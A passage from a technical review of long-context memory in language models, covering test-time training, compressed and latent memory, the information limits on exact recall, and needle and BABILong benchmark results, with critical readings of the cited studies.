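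The evidence for memory is stronger beyond 8,000 tokens, where the sliding window starts to lose text. At 128,000 tokens, a transformer with the same window and no updates had the worst loss of all the models, and adding TTT-E2E to it gave the best. The gap widened as texts grew, which better starting weights alone would not explain, so the updated weights must carry something useful from the older text. The loss is averaged over all tokens, so it doesn't show what they carry. Topic and style help predict far more tokens than a single detail such as a port number does. On tests of exact recall, full attention did much better than TTT-E2E.

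On one H100 GPU, TTT-E2E processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention. Its state stays the same size however long the text is. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* calculates that this state is 51.6% larger than an ordinary transformer's cache at 8,000 tokens. But the ordinary cache is 16 times larger at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000, so TTT-E2E would need about a tenth as much memory at that length.

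The main drawback is training speed. At 8,000 tokens, where developers do most of their training, TTT-E2E was 3.4 times slower than full attention, though it was 1.2 times faster at 128,000. Part of the problem is that the standard fast software for attention can't compute gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues suggest writing new software or adding test-time training to a finished transformer, but they did not try either.

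It is also uncertain whether TTT-E2E would keep its lead over full attention in larger models. The lead shrank as models grew towards 760 million parameters, then roughly levelled off, with a slight further decline. Tandon and colleagues expect that decline to disappear in bigger models, but this is optimistic given that they tested only five sizes.

The model trains on its own output as well as the text it reads, taking a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens it generates. This is a problem for agents, because a wrong guess that an agent writes down goes into the weights along with the facts. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the model could filter or rephrase text before training on it, but they leave this to future work.

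### Adding it to finished models

In 2026, researchers looked for ways to give test-time training to models that companies had already released. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, add no new memory network. They let the last matrix in a model's existing feed-forward networks change while the model reads. After each chunk of text, the update is

$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,\hat V^{\top}Z$$

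where $Z$ contains the signals entering that matrix and $\hat V$ contains the targets it should learn to produce. Many earlier methods took the target from the same token as the key. In the text "port 8443", such a method would teach the matrix to produce something like "port" whenever it meets "port". Feng and colleagues build the target from the tokens that follow, so the matrix learns to produce "8443". They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this makes the right next token more likely and the same-token target does not.

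Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. Feng and colleagues added the method to Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, but these models still needed further training, which took about 35 billion tokens for Qwen3 4B. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 120 billion tokens. It scored 37.4% on the MMLU general-knowledge test, compared with 36.4% for the same model without test-time training, and 32.3% on the harder set of ARC science questions, compared with 33.2%. The method therefore made little difference to general ability. It mainly improved recall from long texts.

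*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the model's own hidden state at the next position as the training target, which also reflects the text before that position. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 5.6 points and Mistral 7B's by 3.7.

Other work changed the memory itself. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) shares one memory across a model's layers instead of giving each layer its own, and improved language modelling with the same amount of state or less. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, mainly to check that training stayed stable. The step from 760 million parameters in Titans to 14 billion in Feng and colleagues' work is real progress, but 14 billion is still small by 2026 standards.

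### When the session ends

These designs normally discard the changed weights. Feng and colleagues reset theirs at the start of each document so that nothing carries over from the previous one. *ATLAS* prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training" because what the model learns is usually lost when the system clears the memory. *Nested Learning* likewise says the knowledge "does not persist once the current context is removed". If a user mentions port 8443 on Friday, the model will therefore be back to its original weights by Monday. Whether models should keep learning across sessions is a wider dispute.

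A system could save the weights instead. The starting weights are the same for everyone, so the system would need to store only the difference for each user or project. *M²AdaptVLA* (2026), a model for controlling robots, already does this to carry its memory from one segment of a recording to the next.

The table gives rough storage estimates based on the published dimensions of the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model. The estimates assume a session of 128,000 tokens and 16 bits per number.

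| What the system stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The session as text | 0.5 megabytes |
| Changes to the weights | 176 megabytes |
| Keys and values in the attention window | 1.2 gigabytes |
| Full KV cache of a similar transformer | 19 gigabytes |

The changed weights take about 350 times as much space as the text, but less than 1% of what a full cache would need. They might be enough on their own if the user is starting a new task, but to resume exactly where it stopped, the model would also need the keys and values in its attention window. *Hibana* (2026) describes a similar requirement for models that mix attention with recurrent layers, where the system has to save the cache and each recurrent layer's state at the same token.

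Serving many users is harder than storing their weights. Providers normally keep costs down by running many requests together through one shared set of weights, but with test-time training, part of the weights is different for each user and keeps changing. *RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) presents a server for this situation. It labels each user's changed weights with an owner and a version number, and it processes requests together only when they are all reading their weights or all updating them. If an update fails, it can return to an earlier version. With eight requests on one GPU, using Qwen3 4B and Feng and colleagues' method, the server generated 275 tokens per second in total, compared with 30 when the requests were handled one at a time.

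Like compressed tokens, a saved difference would work only with the model it came from, so developers would still have to keep the text. The number of updates is another problem for TTT-E2E. Its outer loop prepares the starting weights for at most 128 updates, the number in the longest training texts. An agent that read 128,000 tokens every working day and never reset its weights would make more than 2,500 updates in a month, and Tandon and colleagues' experiments don't show how well the model would work by then.

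## What compressed memory loses in exact recall and multi-step reasoning

A memory of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ possible states, so it can distinguish at most $2^b$ histories, however it encodes them. A random ten-digit phone number has $10^{10}$ possible values, so storing one takes about 33 bits, and storing a list of 1,000 takes about 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. If the memory is ten bits too small to hold the list, the probability that the model reproduces the whole list correctly is at most 1 in 1,024.

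The limit applies to both text files and vectors, but text comes fairly close to it. Ten random digits take ten bytes as text, or 80 bits, which is 2.4 times the minimum. Latent memory uses vectors that take kilobytes each, so for random strings it can save context space and computation but almost certainly not storage.

### Why prose compresses better than passwords

A memory needs fewer bits to store predictable text. If a model gives the next token a probability of $p$, the memory only has to supply $-\log_2 p$ bits to specify it. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and about ten bits for 1/1000. The characters of a password are harder to guess than most words in a sentence, so each one needs more bits.

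In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a single input vector can hold. They froze a model and used gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model could predict a given text from it. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector removed nearly the same amount of uncertainty in both cases, about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. Its 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, could in principle hold 65,536 bits, so the model used about 7% of the space.

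Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as stored if the model predicted 99% of its tokens, given the correct tokens before each one. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test is too lenient. At 1,568 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B passed it by predicting 99.96% of tokens correctly, but when it had to write the text out unaided, only 40% of the tokens were right on average. A wrong token near the beginning caused errors in the rest of the text. Tarasov and colleagues instead added one token at a time and continued only while the model could reproduce everything perfectly. Even by this stricter test, one vector held 1,438 tokens on average.

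Vectors can hold more text than one-pass encoders usually store in them, but using that capacity requires a separate optimisation for every text. According to Kuratov and colleagues, encoders that produce their vectors in one pass rarely compress text beyond about 10:1 without losing information.

### Copying from a state of fixed size

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, applied the counting argument to models that carry a fixed-size state through a text. Suppose the model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$ and then has to write it out again. If its state can take $|S|$ values, then

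$$\text{error}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{|S|}{D^{L}}$$

Once the model has finished reading, its output depends only on its state, so each state leads to one output. There are $D^L$ possible strings, and the model can get at most $|S|$ of them right. This proof doesn't limit the model's weights or the amount of computation per update, so it covers fixed-size memory pools and networks that train while they read, as well as ordinary recurrent models.

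A transformer's cache grows with the text, so it avoids the limits of a fixed-size memory. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier and writing the token that came next. This works as long as no such short sequence occurs twice in the string being copied.

In one set of experiments, transformers with about 160 million parameters needed a hundred times fewer examples to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters than Mamba, a recurrent model of the same size. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer, while one of the transformers remained nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

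Pretrained models showed the same gap. Given a phone book of 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. Shuffling the words of a passage made copying harder for both designs, but much more so for Mamba, which is consistent with the counting argument.

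But the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to store these texts, so the theorem doesn't explain their failure. They had not learned to use the space. In another experiment, more relevant to agents, Mamba perfectly handled texts longer than those in training when it saw the search key before the text, because it could ignore everything except the match. It did badly when the key came after the text. Long-term memory nearly always works under the second condition, since an agent stores things before it knows what anyone will ask.

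### Gist tokens in 2024 and since

*A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) is the best-known study of what learned compression loses. They applied gist tokens, which Mu and colleagues had used for short instructions, to long documents. Their best design divided a text into segments of about 2,000 tokens and inserted one gist token after every four ordinary ones. After each segment, the model kept only the keys and values of the gist tokens.

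With Llama 3.1 8B, this hardly affected performance on questions about retrieved passages or long documents, and the model got better at learning from many worked examples. However, recall of planted strings fell from 93.9% to 40.6%, and to 11.9% at 32:1. The model also got much worse at sorting documents by relevance (reranking).

Deng and colleagues found three failure patterns. One was that the model did worst near the start of a segment, where it had gist tokens but almost no ordinary text to attend to. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, it scored about 32% when its answer began at a segment boundary, compared with 52% overall.

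Compression also tended to lose surprising content. Deng and colleagues planted a sentence about someone's favourite food, or an eight-digit number, in documents about a particular subject. The sentence named either that subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". The choice of name made no difference at 4:1 compression, but at 8:1 the model recalled 50.7% of the foods when the sentence named the subject and 35.8% when it named Mr. Tree. For numbers, the figures were 69.2% and 59.0%. A port number that a user mentions during a conversation about holidays would be at similar risk.

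The last pattern appeared in long copies. When the model had to repeat a 32-digit identifier, its accuracy over all 32 digits was less than half its accuracy over the first four. With full attention, accuracy stayed about the same throughout. Small per-digit error rates are enough to cause this. If a memory gets each digit right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 32 right only 52% of the time.

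Two changes to the training raised recall of planted strings to 62.1% at 4:1 compression but made almost no difference at 32:1. The first made each gist token carry enough information for a small decoder to rebuild the four tokens it stood for, and this produced nearly all of the gain. The second gave more weight to tokens that the model could predict only with help from earlier segments.

In *UniGist*, the same group (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later traced much of the trouble to the segments. They argue that a model trained in segments can predict most tokens from the ordinary text nearby, so training does little to teach it to use gist tokens. UniGist removes the segments and, throughout training, lets each token attend to all earlier gist tokens but only about the last 128 ordinary ones. With this change, the boundary effect almost disappeared.

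The table compares the two studies at a ratio of 4:1. They used different versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so each needs its own baseline. The 2025 baseline was fine-tuned on the same data as UniGist.

| Task | Full attention, 2024 | Gist tokens, 2024 | With both changes | Full attention, 2025 | UniGist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on retrieved passages | 61.8 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 | 71.3 |
| Questions on long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
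| Many worked examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 75.0 | 79.5 | 85.8 |
| Summarising | 23.8 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 26.8 | 22.9 |
| Reranking | 39.9 | 23.4 | 27.4 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Recall of planted strings | 93.9 | 40.6 | 62.1 | 97.4 | 91.3 |

UniGist also had more training than the 2024 models, which may account for some of the improvement. But Activation Beacon, an otherwise similar method that trains in segments, recalled only 61.8% in the same comparison. The 2024 failures therefore came largely from the training and don't show a permanent limit of latent memory. A ratio of 4:1 is modest, though. Latent Compaction's phone-book results at 16:1 are better evidence that higher ratios can preserve exact strings, but that method has to train a new cache for every document.

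### Missing facts and failed combinations

Suppose an agent tells a user that the staging server is reachable from the office, when the firewall blocks its port. The memory may have lost the port number or the firewall rule, or it may have kept both and the model failed to combine them. A tester can check by asking about the port, then the rule, and then reachability, which depends on both. The model has failed to combine the facts only if it answers the first two questions correctly and the third incorrectly.

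A low score on multi-step questions doesn't by itself show whether compression lost the facts or the model failed to combine them. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of surviving compression, all the needed facts are available for 81% of two-fact questions and 66% of four-fact questions. Even a model that reasons perfectly would therefore tend to score lower on questions that need more facts. Either lost facts or weaker reasoning could explain why M+ scores lower than its base model on MuSiQue.

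Models also fail at multi-step reasoning when nothing is compressed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews the "compositionality gap", where a model answers two simple questions correctly but fails the one that joins them. Sometimes the model works out the linking fact in its earlier layers, but the later layers don't use it. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) reports that in text search, nearly half of the failures at individual reasoning steps occurred even though the system had retrieved the right passage. Better search didn't help with those failures. A fair test of compressed memory therefore needs the same model reading the full text as a control.

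There is good evidence that compression loses facts that reasoning needs. *Dynamic Long Context Reasoning over Compressed Memory via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 128 wrong answers from a system that reads a text once and keeps a compressed memory of it. In about 35% of them, the system had filtered out an early clue because nothing it had read so far made the clue look relevant. An agent that reads the firewall rule on Monday and first hears about port 8443 on Thursday could lose the rule in the same way.

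Numbers are a weak point in mathematics too. *LightThinker++* (2026), which compresses a model's reasoning while the model is still working, describes a GSM8K problem that needed the figures 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000. The memory apparently kept only the last two. The model had already reached the right answer in its working, but then wrote a wrong solution. The paper calls such failures common on GSM8K. *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?* (2025) turned soft tokens made from mathematical reasoning back into text and found the same sequence of steps with different numbers and objects. It counts this as a success because the steps can guide the model through a new problem, but an agent recalling last month's budget would need the numbers. Memorilla's split between "why" and "who" questions is similar, in that the gist of a text survives better than its names.

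Tarasov and colleagues provide the clearest case of facts that are present but unusable. They placed a compressed vector in front of the original text, so the model still had every word. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence endings, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. On a general-knowledge test that required written answers, it produced no valid ones. A random vector did little harm. When they stopped the first several layers from attending to the compressed vector, the model's accuracy recovered, but it could no longer recite the text. The vector seems to work by pushing the model towards recitation, which interferes with other tasks.

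Training only for recitation probably caused this, so compressors trained to answer questions may avoid it. The finding still suggests that the poor results when the model read NextMem's vectors directly were not just chance.

*LatentPress* (2026) lists six ways answers go wrong as compression increases. It attributes five to decoding or formatting, including blank output, endless repetition and declining to answer. Only the sixth, a well-formed answer with the wrong fact, counts as lost information. It seems wrong to rule out lost information when a model declines to answer, since the fact may be gone from memory.

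Compression can also hurt long reasoning, because the model has to remember its own earlier steps. In the 2024 gist study, compression did not lower the score on GSM8K, but it lowered the score on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, from 64.8% to 59.2%. Deng and colleagues explain that BBH solutions can run to several hundred tokens and cross segment boundaries, so errors accumulate.

Results for caches that drop entries during reasoning are more encouraging. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) tested several such methods on eight reasoning benchmarks. Methods that keep the most-attended entries did best and occasionally beat the full cache. But compression may also lengthen the reasoning, which accuracy doesn't measure. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports that compressing the cache at a 25% rate made solutions to competition mathematics problems 39% longer with one model and 79% longer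 with another. The models may have been rederiving information they could no longer retrieve from the cache.

### When an agent compresses the same memory again and again

*What to Keep, What to Forget* treats all of these methods as versions of one trade-off, which information theorists call rate–distortion. The rate is the size of the compressed memory, and the distortion is the harm that compression does to later answers. If $H$ is the history, $Q$ a later question and $Y$ the right answer, the aim is to choose a compressor $C$ that solves

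$$\min_C\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\mathcal{U}(C(H),Q),\,Y\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{rate}(C(H))\le B$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the model using the memory, $\ell$ measures how wrong its answer is and $B$ is the budget. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then gives a minimum error rate when the budget is too small:

$$P_{\text{error}}\ \ge\ \frac{H(Y\mid Q)-B-1}{\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

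Here, $H(Y\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. For one random phone number and a ten-bit memory, the minimum error rate is 67%. The simple counting argument gives a minimum of almost 100% in this case, but Fano's inequality also applies to answers that are partly predictable.

The framework is useful for comparing methods, but it underestimates how much an agent loses by compressing before it knows the question. The paper equates this loss with the uncertainty about the question, which is about 10 bits for a phone book of 1,000 equally likely names. But the agent would have to store all 1,000 numbers, which takes 33,000 bits, instead of the 33 bits it would need if it knew which name it would be asked about.

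The paper also includes two small experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one, the model had to find a planted value after various methods had dropped part of its cache. Every method scored close to zero when it kept less than roughly a quarter of the cache. The paper attributes this to the information limit, but a quarter of the cache is still megabytes and the value needed only a few bytes, so the methods had enough room for it but dropped the wrong entries.

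In the other experiment, the model read a long document in pieces, with twelve facts spread through it, and compacted its memory at regular intervals. One version replaced its working memory with a new text summary each time. The other kept every piece in an archive and fetched the relevant one to answer each question. The archive version recalled about 95% of the facts however often it compacted. The summary version recalled 33% to 56%, and did worst when it compacted most often.

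The paper describes the two versions as having the same average budget, but that can only be true of the text in the model's context, because the archive kept the whole document. The experiment is evidence for keeping the original text. It doesn't show whether vectors would have lost more or less than summaries, because neither version used latent memory. More direct evidence on that question comes from Still, where scores for exact strings fell close to zero after repeated compaction of compact caches.

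A stronger model does much better with summaries. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that analyse data and rewrite a text memory as they work. After every rewrite, most models still had 92% to 100% of the values they had computed. Some agents still lost eight points of accuracy on short tasks, where there was little to gain from compaction. Small losses would also add up over a long job. An agent that lost 8% of its values at each rewrite, and never checked the originals, would have 43% left after ten rewrites.

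### Equal budgets and exact strings kept as text

Supporters of latent memory can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that summaries lose details too, so a compressed memory should be compared with a summary of the same size, not with the full text. *BRIEF-Pro* (2025), which shortens documents into ordinary text, typically fails by missing the evidence for one step of a multi-step question, and the paper describes this failure as common among existing methods. On dense records, compact caches have beaten summaries by a wide margin.

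Whether vectors preserve more than text of the same size depends on how size is measured. There is a good case for vectors when size is counted in context positions, since no 15-word summary could preserve a 240-token passage as well as NextMem's 15 vectors do. If size is measured in bytes, the text doesn't need to be compressed at all, because the full passage takes less disk space than the vectors.

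A hybrid system can compress most of a history into vectors or a summary and keep exact strings as text, either in the context or in an archive that the agent can search. *What to Keep, What to Forget* recommends something close to this, with a cheap archive of raw records underneath a lossy layer of general knowledge. Jelassi and colleagues also call for models that combine a fixed-size state with a way to look back at the text.

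Several working systems already combine compression with exact text. *CompactionRL* (2026) summarises an agent's older history but keeps the most recent turns word for word. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) also summarises older history and keeps the latest interaction word for word, and it checks the entries in its summary against the full history. In its data, 90% of the entries that passed from one summary to the next were unchanged, but this figure excludes entries that disappeared. *AbridgeKV* (2026) keeps all of a model's reasoning as readable text and compresses only the cache that later tokens attend to. The full cache still performed better than the compressed one in its tests on 446 competition mathematics problems and in a small trial on code.

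The best evidence for the hybrid comes from AppWorld, where agents completed far fewer tasks without ASTC's protection for exact values. A program can easily spot a port number or an identifier, but it has much more trouble recognizing that the word "never" in "never call the production database" needs the same protection. Keeping the port as text also doesn't ensure that the model will connect it with a firewall rule stored in a vector.

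## How well test-time-trained memory recalls facts from long contexts

A model that keeps training while it processes a long text can predict the text well and still fail to recall a port number from 100,000 tokens earlier. Researchers test recall mainly with strings planted in the text and the BABILong benchmark. Published scores for test-time-trained memory range from nearly perfect to almost zero.

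### What the two tests measure

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides a sentence such as "the magic number is 4823917" in a long, unrelated text, then asks for the number. The tester controls how deep the sentence sits (*You don't need long context*, 2026). Most studies of neural memory use three versions from the RULER suite. In pass-key retrieval, the surrounding text is a few filler sentences, repeated. The number version uses essays instead, and the UUID version replaces the number with a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits.

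A model can't guess the strings hidden in needle tests, so a correct answer shows that its memory kept the string. But the string looks nothing like the text around it, and the model only has to repeat it. Many models now get perfect scores on the easier versions, so *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) describes needle tests as useful only as a basic check.

Their own benchmark simulates characters who move between rooms and carry objects. Each event is described in a short sentence, such as "Mary travelled to the office", and these sentences are scattered through the text of real books. The simplest of the 20 tasks is to say where someone is. Others require combining two or three facts. For example, if Mary picked up the milk and then went to the hallway, the milk is in the hallway. Characters keep moving and only the latest location counts, so the model has to replace old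 facts, as an agent does when a server changes ports.

BABILong can test updating and simple reasoning, but it is a weak test of exact recall. The single-fact task has only six possible answers, so guessing is right about one time in six. Kuratov and colleagues also warn that the small vocabulary of names and places makes the tasks easier for fine-tuned models, which can learn to pick out those words and ignore the surrounding book text. Keeping track of four characters in six rooms takes about ten bits, however long the book is. A fixed-size memory could therefore pass at any length without exceeding the counting limit on what it can store.

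### The results in favour

The original Titans paper tested models with at most 760 million parameters, trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of needles these models found in texts of 16,000 tokens. The third needle is apparently a word. TTT is an earlier test-time-training design, and DeltaNet and Mamba 2 are recurrent models.

| Model | Pass-key | Number | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
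| Titans, memory as a context | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| Titans, memory only | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba 2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The memory-only version provides the most convincing evidence because it has no attention, so its changing weights must have retained the needle across thousands of tokens of other text. However, the comparison leaves out transformers with full attention, which are the strongest competitors on this test.

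On the BABILong benchmark, a small fine-tuned Titans model beat every other system in the comparison, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B with text search. It had about 70 times fewer parameters than the 8B model. "Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time" also reports that Titans can handle more than two million tokens and that it beat GPT-4 when the models saw only a few examples in the prompt, which is surprising for a model this small.

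The comparison after fine-tuning puts the large models at a disadvantage because they had no training on the tasks. When Kuratov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on 1,000 examples of the single-fact task, both scored above 90%, with little difference between short and long inputs. The large models in the comparison are also from 2024 or earlier.

The Recurrent Memory Transformer did well on BABILong without any gradient steps while reading. Kuratov and colleagues built it on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters and 16 memory vectors, and trained it separately on each task with 10,000 examples of up to 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy stayed high up to 10 million tokens, and a later version reached 50 million. The model had learned to skip almost all of the text, as its memory vectors hardly changed while it read the book text and changed visibly when a relevant fact appeared.

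A high BABILong score is therefore weak evidence for test-time training in particular. The Titans paper attributes the model's lead over the Recurrent Memory Transformer to the larger capacity of a memory made of weights. But the Recurrent Memory Transformer's 16 vectors can hold far more than the ten bits the single-fact task requires, so capacity is unlikely to explain the lead, at least on that task.

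### The window explains TTT-E2E's scores

Tandon and colleagues ran the RULER needle tests on the largest models from their main experiment, fine-tuned at a context length of 128,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of pass-keys each model found. The last column gives the percentage of the text that fits in the 8,000-token attention window.

| Tokens in the text | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Key-value binding | Same window, no test-time training | Text in the window |
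|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 100 | 46 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 24 | 22 | 26 | 25 |
| 64,000 | 100 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 128,000 | 99 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6.25 |

TTT-E2E's scores are almost exactly what the window alone would give. Suppose the needle is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, and the model finds every needle in the window. Let $w$ be the share of the text inside the window and $r$ the share of older needles that the model recalls from its weights. Its score is then

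$$s=w+(1-w)\,r\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{s-w}{1-w}$$

At 64,000 tokens, $r$ is 0.6%, and at 128,000 tokens it is slightly below zero, which is effectively zero. The trained weights added almost nothing on this test, since the model with the same window and no updates did just as well.

Results were similar for the other needles. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E found 5% of the numbers and 3% of the UUIDs, while full attention found 86% and 64%. A coding agent built on TTT-E2E could repeat a port number from the last few thousand tokens, but would almost certainly be unable to recall one from earlier in the session.

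Tandon and colleagues accept this, explaining that their method compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant, such as a random string in the middle of a book. Each update averages the gradient over 1,000 tokens, and a needle may account for only 20 of them.

### Rebuilding Titans from the paper

Google did not publish code with the Titans paper, which makes its results hard to check. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) reimplemented the model and found that the original paper left out important details, such as whether the model predicts from all segments of the text or only the last, how many attention heads it has, and whether its main block can be stacked in layers.

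Removing the memory lowered accuracy from 5.5% to 5.2% on a task of filling in missing words in news articles. On film recommendations, a ranking score rose from 0.34 with attention alone to 0.44 with the memory, although an established recommender still did slightly better.

Di Nepi and colleagues then froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory on new articles. Over 50 passes through the data, the scores changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that they slowly got worse. The researchers suggest that the frozen parts still produced keys and values suited to the old memory, so the model couldn't use what the memory had learned.

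This was a small study, with sequences of only 128 to 512 tokens and no needle or BABILong test. Training repeatedly on thousands of articles is also different from reading one text and answering a question about it. The study casts doubt on whether a neural memory can keep improving by itself, but it doesn't contradict the Titans recall scores.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested recall more directly, though with a tiny Titans model whose vectors had 128 numbers. The memory fitted 10, 25 or 50 facts perfectly during training, but the model was right only 0% to 40% of the time when completing a fact in its own words, and 45% to 85% of the time on multiple-choice questions. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve what it has stored.

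### Why the scores disagree

*Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, February 2026) reports new needle results for Titans. Its first author also led the original Titans paper, so this isn't an independent replication, but the new test used UUIDs. The table compares results at 16,000 tokens, in percent.

| Model and study | Access to older text | Pass-key | Number | Hardest needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
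| Titans, memory only, original paper | Memory only | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 (word) |
| Titans, memory only, Behrouz and colleagues | Memory only | 100 | 75.4 | 21.2 (UUID) |
| TTT-E2E, Tandon and colleagues | Memory and an 8K window | 46 | 43 | 44 (UUID) |
| Key-value binding, Tandon and colleagues | Memory and an 8K window | 43 | 43 | 34 (UUID) |

Recall depends heavily on the type of needle. A seven-digit number carries about 23 bits and a UUID up to 128, and every digit has to be right. Titans found 21.2% of the UUIDs, which would mean it got each digit right about 95% of the time if errors in different digits were independent. UUIDs were also hard for the ordinary transformer in the same test, which found 40.8%. Pass-keys are probably easy for Titans because its updates depend on surprise. Once the memory has learned the repeated filler, almost nothing except the pass-key produces a large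 gradient.

It is harder to explain why Titans found every pass-key while the key-value-binding model, which works in much the same way, found none beyond its window. The most likely reason is that the two models had to learn different things in training. Tandon and colleagues trained mainly on 8,000-token texts, the same length as the attention window, so the model could always attend to the exact words. Only the later fine-tuning, with 5% as many tokens, included text outside the window. The memory-only Titans had no attention, so it had to use its memory for older text from the start. Deng and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why models trained in segments fail to use gist tokens.

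Surprise scores can also be a poor guide to which tokens matter. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that a surprise-based memory had learned to retrieve needles. A memory that has only just started to learn gives every token a high surprise score, so high scores marked tokens near the beginning of the text more than important ones. According to the paper, the same bias is likely in Titans, whose surprise signal is closely related.

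The correction also lists mistakes that can make needle-test results look stronger than they are. Some tests supply the correct earlier tokens while the model answers, which rewards copying. Others give each model different texts or use too few examples to tell two models apart.

### Hybrids and larger models in 2026

*Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) added a Titans-style memory to the first four layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Those layers could attend only within segments of 512 tokens, while the later layers kept full attention. At 16,000 tokens, the model with memory found 88% of single needles on average. The original Llama found them all, and the same model without the memory found none. At 32,000 tokens, twice the length of the longest training text, the model with memory found 78.7%.

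Another experiment suggests that the memory did not hold the needles, although these numbers suggest that it did. When Pan and Behrouz restricted the later layers to local segments too, so that older text was available only through the memory, the model no longer retrieved needles reliably. On questions about patient records, the memory raised accuracy from 15.8% to 32.3%, well below the original model's 54.3%. In the main design, the memory probably restored information that the later layers needed to locate the needle, which they then read from the cache using full attention. A hybrid's high needle score is therefore poor evidence about its memory unless researchers also test the model with older text available only through the memory.

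The same caution applies to models that add test-time training but keep full attention. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* reports higher average RULER scores for four released models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen3 4B at 16,000 tokens, while scores at 4,000 tokens fell slightly for two of the models. In the same tests, a method from Feng and colleagues often made recall worse. Test-time training can thus help a model use text it can already attend to, but it doesn't shrink the cache.

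Test-time-trained memory still recalls facts less accurately than full attention when it has to replace it. *Modular TTT* (2026) tested models with 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters and found that they matched other recurrent designs on some needle tests but did worse than a Llama-style transformer. It calls such memories "not yet reliable exact-recall mechanisms". In *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, the best 1.3-billion-parameter model answered 43.6% of questions about real documents, compared with 53.3% for full attention, even though the texts were only 2,000 tokens long.

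The most favourable recent result is from *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026). Each test text contained five needles, each pairing a four-character key with a six-digit value. The model updated its memory after reading the whole text, and in some tests it read the text up to four times before answering. Its recall held up at 128,000 tokens, whereas full attention deteriorated quickly on texts longer than those in training. This full-attention baseline is weak, since the transformer that Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned at 128,000 tokens found nearly every pass-key. Rereading also multiplies the computation, which the memory is meant to reduce.

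Another approach is to let the memory grow. Behrouz and colleagues save a copy of the memory's weights after each segment of 16 to 512 tokens. A later query $q$ consults the current memory $M^{(s)}$ and all the saved copies:

$$y=\gamma^{(s)}M^{(s)}(q)+\sum_{i<s}\gamma^{(i)}M^{(i)}(q)$$

The weights $\gamma^{(i)}$ are larger for segments that resemble the current token's context. At 16,000 tokens, weighting segments this way raised Titans' score from 75.4% to 88.2% on numbers and from 21.2% to 32.2% on UUIDs. Across six tests of finding facts in real documents, its average score rose from 31.8% to 40.5%, close to the transformer's 41.0%.

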